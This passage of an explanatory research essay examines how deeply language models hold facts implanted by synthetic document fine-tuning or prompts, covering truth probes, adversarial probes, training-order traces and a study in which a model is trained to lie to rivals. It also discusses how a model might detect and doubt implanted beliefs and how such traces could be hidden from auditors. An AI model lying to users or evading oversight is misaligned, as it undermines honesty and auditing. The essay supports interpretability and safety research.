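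Even good explanations can mislead. The copy of the model fine-tuned on the belief has seen far more supporting detail than the copy given the belief in context, so it may defend the belief longer in a debate simply because it has more to say.

The opposite failure is just as likely, because developers train chat models to be agreeable, and a model that gives in to any confident user will abandon true facts as well as false ones. RIT's report *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* notes that a nudge from the user can be enough to make GPT invent facts. In the push-back test, the user claims to have checked authoritative references, so a model without access to them might reasonably become less certain, whether its original answer was true or false.

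### Putting genuine facts through the same test

An experimenter can control for both stubbornness and compliance by challenging genuine knowledge in the same way. If the cake copy gives up the 450°F figure after two rebuttals, the experimenter can test whether it also gives up the fact that yeast makes bread rise. Belief depth means resemblance to genuine knowledge, so an implanted fact's score means little without this comparison.

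Slocum and colleagues come closest to running it in an experiment with search results. They put a model with implanted facts in a fictional agent setting and asked it an open-ended question. They also supplied the beginning of its response, in which it had already used a web search tool and received the full true account. Belief in the implanted facts fell substantially, which looks like evidence that the belief was shallow.

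They then reversed the test by giving the original model, which had learned the true facts, a search result containing the false account. Its answers often switched to the false account. For most types of fact, the false search result moved the original model about as far from the truth as the true one moved the implanted model towards it. Strong evidence in the context overrode genuine knowledge as well as implanted facts, so the test did not distinguish between them.

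The effect of the evidence depended heavily on its source. The full account changed the answers least when it was in a system prompt and most when it was on a page found by searching. Evidence from a user fell in between, and had more effect when the user sounded more confident and authoritative. In every form, the full account changed the answers far more than a warning or an argument did. A copy with the implanted false fact that can browse the web will find 350°F in almost any cake recipe, so it may stop giving the false answer in use even if no debate changed its answer.

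The reversed search test compares two models, and fine-tuning may have changed how compliant the model is in general. It would be better to challenge genuine and implanted facts within the same fine-tuned model. The experimenter would record how often the model asserts each fact before and after the challenge, then divide the second rate by the first to get the share kept. The invented figures below show why the raw score can mislead.

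| Model | Fact | Asserted before | Asserted after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | Genuine | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Stubborn | Implanted | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Compliant | Genuine | 98% | 49% | 50% |
| Compliant | Implanted | 90% | 45% | 50% |

By the definition of belief depth, the compliant model's implanted fact did better on this test than the stubborn model's. The compliant model responds to a challenge in exactly the same way whether the fact is implanted or genuine, while the stubborn model gives up the implanted fact more readily than the genuine one. Judged only by the rate after the challenge, the implanted fact would seem much more deeply held in the stubborn model, at 81% against 45%.

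A model may defend the boiling point of water more firmly than the date of a minor battle, so the comparison should use genuine facts that the model asserts about as confidently as the implanted belief before the challenge. Challenging implanted true facts as well would help show whether a weakness comes from the training method or from a conflict with the model's other beliefs.

In a debate, the second model can attack the false 450°F claim with sound arguments but has to invent bad ones to attack a genuine fact, so the false claim would face a stronger challenge. The push-back test avoids this problem because its rebuttals contain no arguments and can be worded identically for both claims.

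## Truth probes and how context moves them

Whether a model keeps or drops the 450°F claim under pressure may depend only on its general tendency to agree with users. Truth probes avoid this problem by scoring a statement from the model's activations rather than its replies. Ideally, a probe would score "Cakes bake at 450°F" as true in the copy fine-tuned on the claim and false in the copy given it in a prompt. The usual kind of probe doesn't do this, and one likely reason is that a prompt changes the activations the probe reads.

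### How a truth probe works

Building a probe takes four steps:

1. *Choose statements.* The experimenter collects simple statements that the model surely has right, half of them true and half false.
2. *Record activations.* The model reads each statement, and the experimenter saves the activation vector at one layer and one token, usually the last.
3. *Fit a direction.* The experimenter looks for a direction in the space of activations that has the true statements towards one end and the false ones towards the other.
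4. *Score new statements.* The score of a new statement depends on how far its activation lies along that direction.

Several groups had trained truth probes by 2023, but much later work builds on *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Marks and Tegmark used deliberately simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested whether a probe trained on one subject worked on others. To find the best place to read activations, they copied them from a run on a true sentence placing Toronto in Canada into a run on a false one placing Chicago there, and checked which copies changed whether the model labelled the sentence true or false. Copying activations at the last word of the sentence and the full stop after it had a strong effect, so the model probably stores information about the whole statement there.

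Their preferred direction is the *difference of means*. After subtracting the overall average from every activation, let μ₊ be the mean for true statements and μ₋ the mean for false ones. Then

θ = μ₊ − μ₋ and *p*(*x*) = σ(θ · *x*), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where *x* is a statement's activation and *p*(*x*) is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. The common alternative is *logistic regression*, which uses *p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *x*) and searches for the direction *w* that minimises

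L(*w*) = −Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*(*x*ᵢ))]

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the methods differ. The activations below are invented.

| Statement | True? | Activation | Minus the average, (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (7, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Osaka is in Japan | Yes | (5, 2) | (1, −1) |
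| Paris is in Japan | No | (3, 4) | (−1, 1) |
| Osaka is in France | No | (1, 2) | (−3, −1) |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so θ = (4, 0). The four statements score 12, 4, −4 and −12, and the probe classifies all of them correctly. Logistic regression gives a different direction, (1, −1). Naming Paris instead of Osaka raises both numbers by 2, and subtracting one from the other cancels that effect. The scores are then 2, 2, −2 and −2, up to a constant factor, which separates the true statements from the false ones more cleanly.

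Now suppose that "Cakes bake at 450°F" has the activation (5, 4), or (1, 1) after subtraction. The difference-of-means probe gives it a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98, while logistic regression gives it a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. Both probes classify every training statement correctly, but they can still score a new statement differently.

Neither method is always better. For new statements of the same kind as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark replace θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix of the activations. This discounts features like the city's name, much as logistic regression does. They use θ itself for statements of a different kind.

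They also tested whether the model uses these directions. They trained probes on sentences about cities, including negated ones, then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.33, although both probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

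A probe could also succeed by detecting how probable a text is. Negated sentences help rule this out. For example, "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark trained one probe to separate likely from unlikely text. It did worse than chance on some statements where probability and truth diverged, so the models represent something about truth beyond probability.

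Later work complicated the idea of a single truth direction by showing that a probe's result depends on its layer and on the kind of statement it was trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards gives 0. A probe trained on simple statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it scored close to 0 on the negated versions. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Probes could read the truth of sums only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts did poorly on statements that required counting through a list.

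### The standard probe on prompted and implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 200 true and false question-and-answer statements in chat format from DBpedia14, a collection of facts based on Wikipedia. The probes also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements.

To test a false fact, the researchers paired a multiple-choice question with each of its answers in turn. For cakes, this gives one statement ending in 450°F and another ending in 350°F. The belief rate is the share of questions for which the probe scores the false statement (450°F) as true and the true one (350°F) as false. Scoring both as true doesn't count, and random guessing would give a belief rate of about 25%.

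Prompted and implanted facts both scored high in every category except egregious facts. In both kinds of model, the false claim's activations looked more like those of known truths, and the true claim's looked more like those of known falsehoods. So this probe does not distinguish prompted facts from implanted ones. It also does not help with the cake claim, which is one of the egregious facts on which neither method did well.

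In their introduction, Slocum and colleagues nevertheless say that prompted beliefs have internal representations distinct from those of genuine knowledge. That claim rests on a stricter test, in which they trained probes on the implanted facts themselves in a smaller model. The paper's own results show that an ordinary truth probe usually doesn't expose a prompted fact, though someone who read only the introduction might expect it to. Other ways of reading activations can also disagree with the standard probe. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into words, and found that an ordinary model registered prompted false facts as false.

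### Why a prompt can change the score

The probe reads the last token's activation, which also carries information from the system prompt. When the prompted copy processes "450°F", the activation at that position can reflect a passage in the prompt that supports that temperature.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this effect with probes trained on statements without any context. In one example, the model reads a question about whether New York's shortest days fall in December or June, then premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and then a proposed answer. One logistic-regression probe on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave answers an average score of 0.50 without premises, 0.78 when the premises supported the answer, and 0.24 when they contradicted it.

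They also responded to irrelevant text. Unrelated premises moved this probe's scores about 90% as far as the real ones did, and strings of random characters moved them just as far. Training the probe with premises present cut these errors by a third to a half. If the cake score changes after someone adds a baking prompt, the change could therefore be partly due to adding any prompt at all. The equally long prompt about Roman concrete, already a useful control for behaviour, is needed here too.

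The response to real premises was still partly systematic. When Schouten and colleagues pushed the activations of a premise towards "false", the scores of answers that depended on it fell by up to about ten percentage points. So how a model represents the truth of one sentence affects how it represents the truth of later ones. They also compared versions of the OLMo model with and without instruction training. In the later layers, the instruction-trained version seemed more likely to represent earlier statements as true, even when this contradicted its own evaluation. If this holds for chat models generally, they are biased towards representing claims in a system prompt as true.

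The way truth directions form suggests another reason why context could move them. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts. Later it learned to separate true from false along a line, because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next. A direction learned for that purpose might well respond to what the surrounding text treats as true, as well as to the facts stored in the weights.

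Sensitivity to context is often useful, because a model that answers questions about a supplied document should treat statements as true when the document supports them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained on plain factual statements generalise to this setting, in tests on question answering and summarisation. But a probe with this ability can't show whether the model has accepted a claim or is only tracking what its prompt contains.

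### Conversations that reverse the score

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the change goes as far as a complete reversal. Lampinen and colleagues trained probes on yes-or-no questions with the answer attached, mostly using Google's Gemma 3 model with 27 billion weights. Their measure is

margin = Σᵢ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)]

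where φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, *a*ᵢ⁺ is the correct answer to question *q*ᵢ, and *a*ᵢ⁻ is the wrong one. A positive margin means that correct answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that the probe has them backwards.

They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few wrong answers. The margin turned negative, even for basic science. The probe might have been detecting which answer was appropriate in the conversation, since in ordinary use that is also the true answer. They therefore trained new probes on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by whether they were factually true. All their later experiments used these more robust probes.

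The more robust probes still failed when Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations, one in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and another in which it makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions related to each conversation. The model's answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy was still 95% on general questions but fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras.

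Gemma had not written these conversations, but one it did write had a similar effect. When the script was an argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. Science fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations change to suit the role it is playing, without a more basic change in what it knows or believes. The 12-billion-weight Gemma also showed reversals, but the 4-billion-weight version showed little change, so the problem may be worse in larger models.

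They tested only a few conversations, and the right answers about machine consciousness are disputable, which is partly why they added the chakras. Even so, the pattern suggests that checking a probe requires questions that the prompt bears on, because general facts are the least likely to be affected. With the 450°F prompt in place, a probe could still recognise that sound can't travel through a vacuum but be unreliable about cakes.

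### Rotated and stretched truth directions

A truth direction can change in angle or in length, and Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured both. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false completion from that for a true one. They call the result *v*ₙ when there is no added context and *v*꜀ when there is. The angle φ between the two vectors and the relative magnitude *r* are given by

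cos φ = (*v*꜀ · *v*ₙ) / (‖*v*꜀‖ ‖*v*ₙ‖) and *r* = ‖*v*꜀‖² / ‖*v*ₙ‖²

The formulas imply that a probe still using the old direction, *v*ₙ, would measure √*r* · cos φ times the original gap between true and false statements. If context turned the vector by 60° and raised *r* to 1.2, the probe would measure only 55% of the original gap, even though true and false statements had moved further apart. At 90° the probe would measure no gap, and beyond that it would rank false statements above true ones.

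In four models with 3 to 12 billion weights, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and much closer in the middle layers, but never lined up completely. In the later layers, the angle between them stayed about the same or grew again. Context usually increased the separation between true and false statements, though not in every model and dataset.

The truth vector turned further when passages contradicted what the models had learned in training than when they agreed with it. In the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did. Agreeing passages turned it no further than random text, within measurement uncertainty. The prompt claiming that cakes bake at 450°F most resembles the contradicting passages, so it is the kind of context most likely to disturb the probe.

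These angles don't directly measure belief. Adarsh and colleagues obtained each pair of activations by telling the model to support a statement and then to refute it, so part of each vector may represent the instruction. The angles also did not consistently predict how much context changed the model's answer probabilities.

An instruction can greatly change the direction a truth probe finds, even if it adds no facts. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely matching directions, so the difference seems to come from asking the model to judge a statement rather than just read it. A probe trained in one of these settings can give misleading scores in the other.

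### When the truth and the expected answer are the same

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains why a probe can have this problem even when its training data contains no mistakes. A model plays a game in which its system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. When an ally or a rival asks for the bit, the model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

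| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an experimenter trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The truth and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so fitting a probe for either one uses the same activations and labels and returns the same direction. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*, and adding more examples of the same kind cannot fix it.

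With a rival, the true and prescribed labels are opposites. The probe's AUROC for truth, *A*, is the probability that a trial with a secret bit of 1 scores higher than a trial with a secret bit of 0. Judging the same scores by the prescribed answers swaps the two groups, so the AUROC becomes 1 − *A*. A very low AUROC for truth therefore means a very high AUROC for the prescribed answers, and doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

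Jayabahu trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth when tested on conversations with rivals. Another probe, trained on conversations with both groups using the actual bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. Jayabahu also changed the letters that stood for 0 and 1 from trial to trial, so neither probe could succeed by recognising a particular output symbol.

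Aliasing makes it uncertain what the probe measures, but the probe doesn't necessarily follow the prescribed answer. For two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes trained only on allies still tracked the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt stated the bit outright, and the probe may just have read a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. There, a mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models that Jayabahu tested on this version lied to rivals reliably.

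Comparing separately trained probes creates another problem. Jayabahu gave the 8-billion-weight Llama various system prompts telling it to deceive rivals. Under one of these prompts, a probe trained for that prompt had an AUROC of 0.080 on rivals, while a probe trained under a different prompt and not retrained scored 0.986. Both had been perfect on new conversations with allies. If an experimenter trains one probe on the prompted cake copy and another on the implanted copy, a difference between the results may therefore come from the probes themselves. Using one fixed probe for both copies avoids this, but a fixed probe can also fail when the task changes, so it is safer to report results from both fixed and separately trained probes.

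### What the training data must contain

Ordinary truth probes have the same weakness as the probe trained on allies. In their training statements, the true answer is also the one the model would normally give, and nothing in the context favours a different one. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude *compliance* from their definition of truth, giving the example of a model that places Paris in Egypt when told to answer incorrectly. A system prompt in favour of 450°F creates a similar case. When a standard probe scores the 450°F claim as true, it may be detecting the answer the prompt calls for.

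To separate these possibilities, the training data needs false prompts about subjects *other* than cakes. Baking with yeast can serve as an example.

| System prompt | Statement to score | True? | Favoured answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yeast makes bread rise | Yes | Yes |
| None | Yeast stops bread rising | No | No |
| Claims that yeast stops bread rising | Yeast makes bread rise | Yes | No |
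| Claims that yeast stops bread rising | Yeast stops bread rising | No | Yes |

The last two columns match in the rows without a prompt and differ in the two rows with one. A probe trained on all four kinds of row, with the "True?" column as its labels, can't succeed just by tracking the favoured answer. The data should also include prompts that make true claims, or the probe could learn to label anything a prompt supports as false.

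Lampinen and colleagues' results show that training a probe on one kind of misleading prompt is not enough. Their probes were trained to stay accurate under "opposite day" prompts but still failed on questions about the subject of a long conversation. The training data should therefore include persuasive passages, replayed conversations and instructions to pretend, each with questions on its own subject. Before using the probe on cakes, the experimenter should test it on new subjects and on a style of prompt absent from the training data.

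If such a probe still scores 450°F as true and 350°F as false in the prompted copy, that is fairly good evidence that the prompt has changed more than just the expected answer. If it scores them the other way round, the result is harder to interpret, because the probe may only be recovering the 350°F that remains in the weights, and information a probe can recover need not affect what the model does. In Jayabahu's fully deceptive Gemma model, pushing activations along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

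Aliasing also weakens the standard probe's result for implanted facts, because 450°F is both the claim under test and the answer the implanted copy is likely to give. An experimenter could tell that copy to answer every question incorrectly and score the same two statements again. If the scores swapped along with the answers, the probe would probably be measuring which answer the model gives. If 450°F still scored as true while the model was writing 350°F, the case for an implanted belief would be stronger.

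## Probes trained to pick out implanted facts

An ordinary truth probe learns from plain truths and from plain falsehoods that the model would not assert. It can therefore show that "Cakes bake at 450°F" looks more like a truth than a falsehood in the implanted copy, but not that it looks exactly like a truth. Slocum and colleagues use a stricter test, checking whether any direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. They search for such a direction by training *adversarial probes* on the implanted facts themselves, labelling the false ones as false even though the model now asserts them.

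As an easier alternative, they also combined the ordinary probe with a challenge, a system prompt warning the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false. The probe's belief rate then fell further for prompted facts than for implanted ones. But the warning also makes a prompted model more likely to give the true answer, so the probe may add no information beyond the model's replies.

### Sixty subjects, one left out

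Taken literally, the stricter question is too easy. Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B, the model in this experiment, contains 4,096 numbers. With that many numbers, some direction will separate almost any few hundred statements into whatever groups the experimenter chooses. A direction is only interesting if it also works on facts that weren't used to choose it.

Slocum and colleagues therefore treated the 20 false and 20 true facts implanted in that model, plus the 20 kept out of its training, as 60 separate subjects. They trained each probe on layer 15 activations for 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. For subject *k*, the probe's direction is

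*w*₍₋ₖ₎ = argmin Σⱼ≠ₖ Σᵢ ℓ(*y*ⱼᵢ, *w* · *x*ⱼᵢ)

where *x*ⱼᵢ is the activation for statement *i* about subject *j*, *y*ⱼᵢ records whether the statement is true, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong or uncertain score. To detect the cake claim, a probe would have to use something it had learned from other subjects, such as Roman concrete or the Berlin Wall. The test therefore looks for a mark that implanted falsehoods have in common. A peculiarity of the cake claim alone would go unnoticed.

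The three groups of facts stop the probe from taking shortcuts. The examples below are illustrative.

| Group | Statement | Label | In the synthetic documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted false | Cakes bake at 450°F | False | Yes |
| | Cakes bake at 350°F | True | No |
| Implanted true | Yeast makes bread rise | True | Yes |
| | Yeast stops bread rising | False | No |
| Never implanted | Sound can't cross a vacuum | True | No |
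| | Sound can cross a vacuum | False | No |

The implanted true facts keep the probe from succeeding by labelling everything from the synthetic documents as false, since that rule would be right about 450°F but wrong about yeast. The facts that were never implanted are used to check that the probe still recognises genuine knowledge. Ordinary truth probes can fail by tracking the model's preferred answer. This probe would get 450°F wrong if it did that, because the model gives 450°F as its answer and the label marks it false.

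### Which facts the probes detected

The adversarial probes detected most of the false facts, whether Slocum and colleagues had supplied them in a prompt, edited them into the weights or implanted them by synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). The probes missed only the most plausible facts implanted by SDF. These were all the events after the knowledge cutoff (AKC facts) and three of the five events before it (BKC facts).

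This test does little to tell the two copies apart on the cake claim, because the claim is egregious and the probes detected egregious facts whether they were implanted by SDF or supplied in the prompt. The results differ only for more plausible falsehoods, where the probes may detect a prompted event but miss the same event implanted by SDF.

The AKC result is also weaker than it looks, because the original model already favoured many of those falsehoods. The BKC facts are better evidence, but there were only five. Even if they were a random sample of such facts, three out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

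Slocum and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the implanted true facts. This let the probe use signs of synthetic training as well as signs of falsehood, and it detected more of the BKC facts. The probe still often classified two of the five BKC facts, and all the AKC facts, as true. The difference in results between the two experiments suggests that SDF leaves some trace that doesn't depend on whether a fact is true.

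Classifiers can also detect direct edits to the weights. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained them to recognise edited facts from a model's activations or output probabilities. They worked reliably across two language models and four editing methods, even with little training data. Unlike the adversarial probes, which were meant to detect falsehood, these classifiers were meant to detect editing, but a probe trained on edited falsehoods could use some of the same signs.

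### Why a detected fact may still be believed

Slocum and colleagues write in a summary of their work that when a probe classifies implanted facts correctly, this suggests the model "knows" which ones are false. They are more careful in the paper, where they warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". For example, a person might remember which facts they learned from one excitable teacher and still believe all of them.

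A small invented example shows how a probe could detect 450°F in a model that fully accepts it. Suppose the activations contain just two relevant numbers. One is 1 if the model accepts the statement and 0 if it doesn't. The other is 1 if the model associates the statement with words like "surprising". The probe calculates

score = accepted − surprising − 0.5

and labels a statement true if its score is positive.

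| Statement | Accepted | Surprising | Score | Probe's label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast makes bread rise | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | True | Yes |
| Yeast stops bread rising | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | False | Yes |
| Cakes bake at 450°F | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | False | Yes |
| Cakes bake at 350°F | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | False | No |

The probe gets 450°F right only because of the tone of the documents. It gets 350°F wrong, but the belief rate that Slocum and colleagues define for their ordinary probe wouldn't show that mistake, because that rate counts only questions where the probe gets both statements backwards. Reporting the scores for the two statements separately would therefore help. A probe that also labels 350°F as true must be using more than a mark on the implanted claim.

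A probe may reliably find a distinction that has no effect on the model's behaviour. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies probes fitted by ordinary least squares with no *regularisation*, the usual penalty on large weights. Such probes put most of their weight on directions in which the activations barely vary and which the network doesn't use. An experimenter can check for this by swapping the values along the probe's direction between two runs and seeing whether the output changes as expected. For the cake claim, one run could be on 450°F and the other on an ordinary truth. If the model still recommended 450°F just as often after the swap, the probe would probably have found a distinction that the model doesn't use.

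Another check is to compare the adversarial probe's direction with that of an ordinary truth probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that the direction separating false statements people in a past era believed from false statements they did not believe was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's direction. A model can therefore represent whether people of that era would say something separately from whether it is true. An adversarial probe could likewise have found a property of implanted falsehoods other than falsity.

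Some evidence also suggests that a model doesn't represent its implanted fact as false. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens to look for words such as "wrong" in the activations of models trained by SDF. These words did not appear for a model's own implanted fact the way they did for other false facts.

### Traces of when a fact was learned

A probe might pick out implanted facts by when the model learned them. The cake documents are normally the last thing the implanted copy learned from, and *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) shows that activations can carry information about the order of training.

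The researchers took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias, so that pretraining could give no clue to the answers. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another. Then they asked the model who each alias was and averaged the activations for each group. All six averages fell in exact training order along the direction *c*₁ − *c*₆, where *c*₁ is the average for the first group and *c*₆ is the average for the last. A direction calculated from some fine-tuning runs also worked on runs with different aliases, which suggests that the direction existed before the fine-tuning.

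Probes distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probes had not been trained on. Accuracy was about 85% with LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B, which is close to Slocum and colleagues' setting. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate.

The signal seems to reflect mainly how recently the model was trained on the material, and partly how much. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the model on an earlier group, that group moved to the "recent" end. Tripling the training on a group also pushed it in that direction. Simple explanations such as larger activations or greater confidence did not account for most of the effect.

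Further training weakened the signal but didn't remove it. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, probes still told the first group from the last with 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Recency alone doesn't explain this result, since by then the model had seen every group equally recently. Mixing in other material later may therefore not completely hide that the cake claim was added late.

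Slocum and colleagues cite this work as a reason for including implanted true facts, which the model was trained on just as recently as the false ones. However, the control may be incomplete. If the model had already learned the true facts in pretraining, they appeared in both its pretraining data and the synthetic documents, whereas the claim that 450°F is the standard temperature for baking cakes appeared almost entirely in the synthetic documents. A probe might detect that difference. True events from after the knowledge cutoff would be a better match, because they too would appear only in the synthetic documents.

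### What the probe responds to

Slocum and colleagues looked for the clues their probe used with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. It approximates an activation *h* as

*h* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

where *b* is a constant vector, *d*ᵢ is the direction for dictionary entry (or *feature*) *i*, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Most of the *f*ᵢ are zero. They took the dot product of the probe's direction with each *d*ᵢ and examined the 20 features with the largest scores, positive or negative. A positive score means that the feature pushes the probe towards "true".

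| What activates the feature | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about geography and history | −0.36 | 3 |
| Normal data or majority groups, as opposed to outliers | +0.34 | 4 |
| Labels in classification tasks, especially true and false | +0.33 | 5 |
| Traditional or cautious choices | +0.31 | 6 |
| Conspiracy theories and unsupported claims | −0.29 | 8 |
| Impossible "what if" questions | −0.26 | 14 |

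Some of these features are what one would expect of any truth probe, but those for normality and caution are odder. Slocum and colleagues suspect that these two come from words of surprise in the synthetic documents, which also make it useful for auditors to ask about surprising beliefs. The implanted true facts control for this only if their documents contain as many such words, which is unlikely. A model generating the documents would be more likely to write with surprise about bakers using 450°F than about yeast making bread rise, so surprising true facts would make a stronger control.

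The "what if" feature could count more heavily against the idea that models believe implanted facts, but the evidence is weak. It responds to questions such as how much helium it would take to float an elephant, or what would happen if someone tried to hit a baseball travelling at 90% of the speed of light. If a model represents its implanted facts in a similar way, it may be treating them as part of an imaginary world. But the feature may simply be responding to subject matter, since one of the false facts was that angry honeybees can break the sound barrier, which is similar to a baseball travelling near the speed of light. The feature also ranked only 14th.

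The list describes one probe, fitted by difference of means. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the most important features of a logistic-regression truth probe changed with the strength of regularisation, so such a probe has no single list of features to interpret. Difference of means is a sensible method here because it has no regularisation strength to choose, but a different linear probe could detect the same implanted facts using other features.

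### Could a model suspect its own beliefs?

If a probe can use signs of synthetic training, a capable model might be able to do so as well. It could initially believe 450°F, then doubt that belief after noticing that it has the marks of an implanted fact. Slocum and colleagues raise this possibility for models that know about SDF, which is why they ran the experiment without implanted true facts. A model looking for reasons to be suspicious could use a sign of synthetic text even if that sign has no connection with falsehood.

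Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can use part of this information. They trained a model on two groups of aliases, one after the other, then fine-tuned it to report which stage an alias came from. It was right about 80% of the time for aliases left out of that extra fine-tuning. It is not known whether models can do this without being taught. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ask whether a model that discovered one implanted belief could use the training-order signal to find others implanted at the same time.

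So far, models seem to make little use of such clues. Slocum and colleagues asked the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rate how machine-generated the training documents looked. It rated the documents on many subjects as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. The trained models then rated documents on their own implanted subject as more realistic than the original model had and, for some of the more plausible facts, as more realistic than real web pages.

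These results concern how a model judges documents, not how it examines its own beliefs. They also come from a 2025 study of a model that had no particular reason to look for implanted facts. A more capable model that had read about SDF and had an incentive to find its false beliefs might behave differently.

Developers could make the signs of an implanted belief less useful by training the model on large amounts of *true* synthetic text, so that a synthetic origin no longer suggests a falsehood. They could also remove wording that expresses surprise from the documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest looking for ways to make an implanted belief appear to have been learned long ago. Each of these methods would also make the belief harder for an outside auditor to find.

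### Limits of the experiment

Slocum and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to save computation, because implanting 40 facts took about 1.6 million documents. They justify the choice by noting that implanted beliefs are at least as strong in larger models. But that evidence comes from the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the internal marks of implanted facts become fainter or clearer with size.

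Layer 15 is a reasonable layer to probe. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, the early-layer probes that failed on negated sentences were mostly detecting whether a sentence was affirmative or negative. At layer 7, this distinction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a direction that worked for both kinds of sentence accounted for about 10%. These shares were still changing at layer 12. Layer 15 comes after the layers where this problem is worst, but a fact that a probe misses there could still be detectable in a later layer.

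The probes were also linear, so they could only add up evidence along one direction. A linear probe can't apply a rule such as "being surprising counts against a claim about recent events but not against one about physics" unless some direction already represents that combination. A more flexible classifier could, and might detect the three BKC facts that the linear probes missed. But it would also memorise its training examples more easily, and would need many more than 20 implanted falsehoods to train on.

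## Finding which source an answer came from

A probe that picks out the implanted 450°F may be detecting how the model acquired the claim, whether or not the model accepts it. Researchers can also study directly where a particular answer came from. A *source probe* is a classifier that uses activations to predict whether the model took an answer from its weights or from its context. A *source report* is the model's own statement of which of the two it used.

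### When the context contradicts the weights

The source of an answer is easiest to identify when the weights and the context support different answers. For example, if the original model reads a passage recommending 450°F for cakes, an answer of 450°F came from the passage and an answer of 350°F came from its weights. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) labels answers this way, with a third label for those that match neither source.

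Models vary widely in which source they follow. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to rely more on what they had memorised, but changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. A prompted cake copy that answers 350°F to one question may therefore answer 450°F to a slightly different one, so its answer to one wording is weak evidence of how it will answer others.

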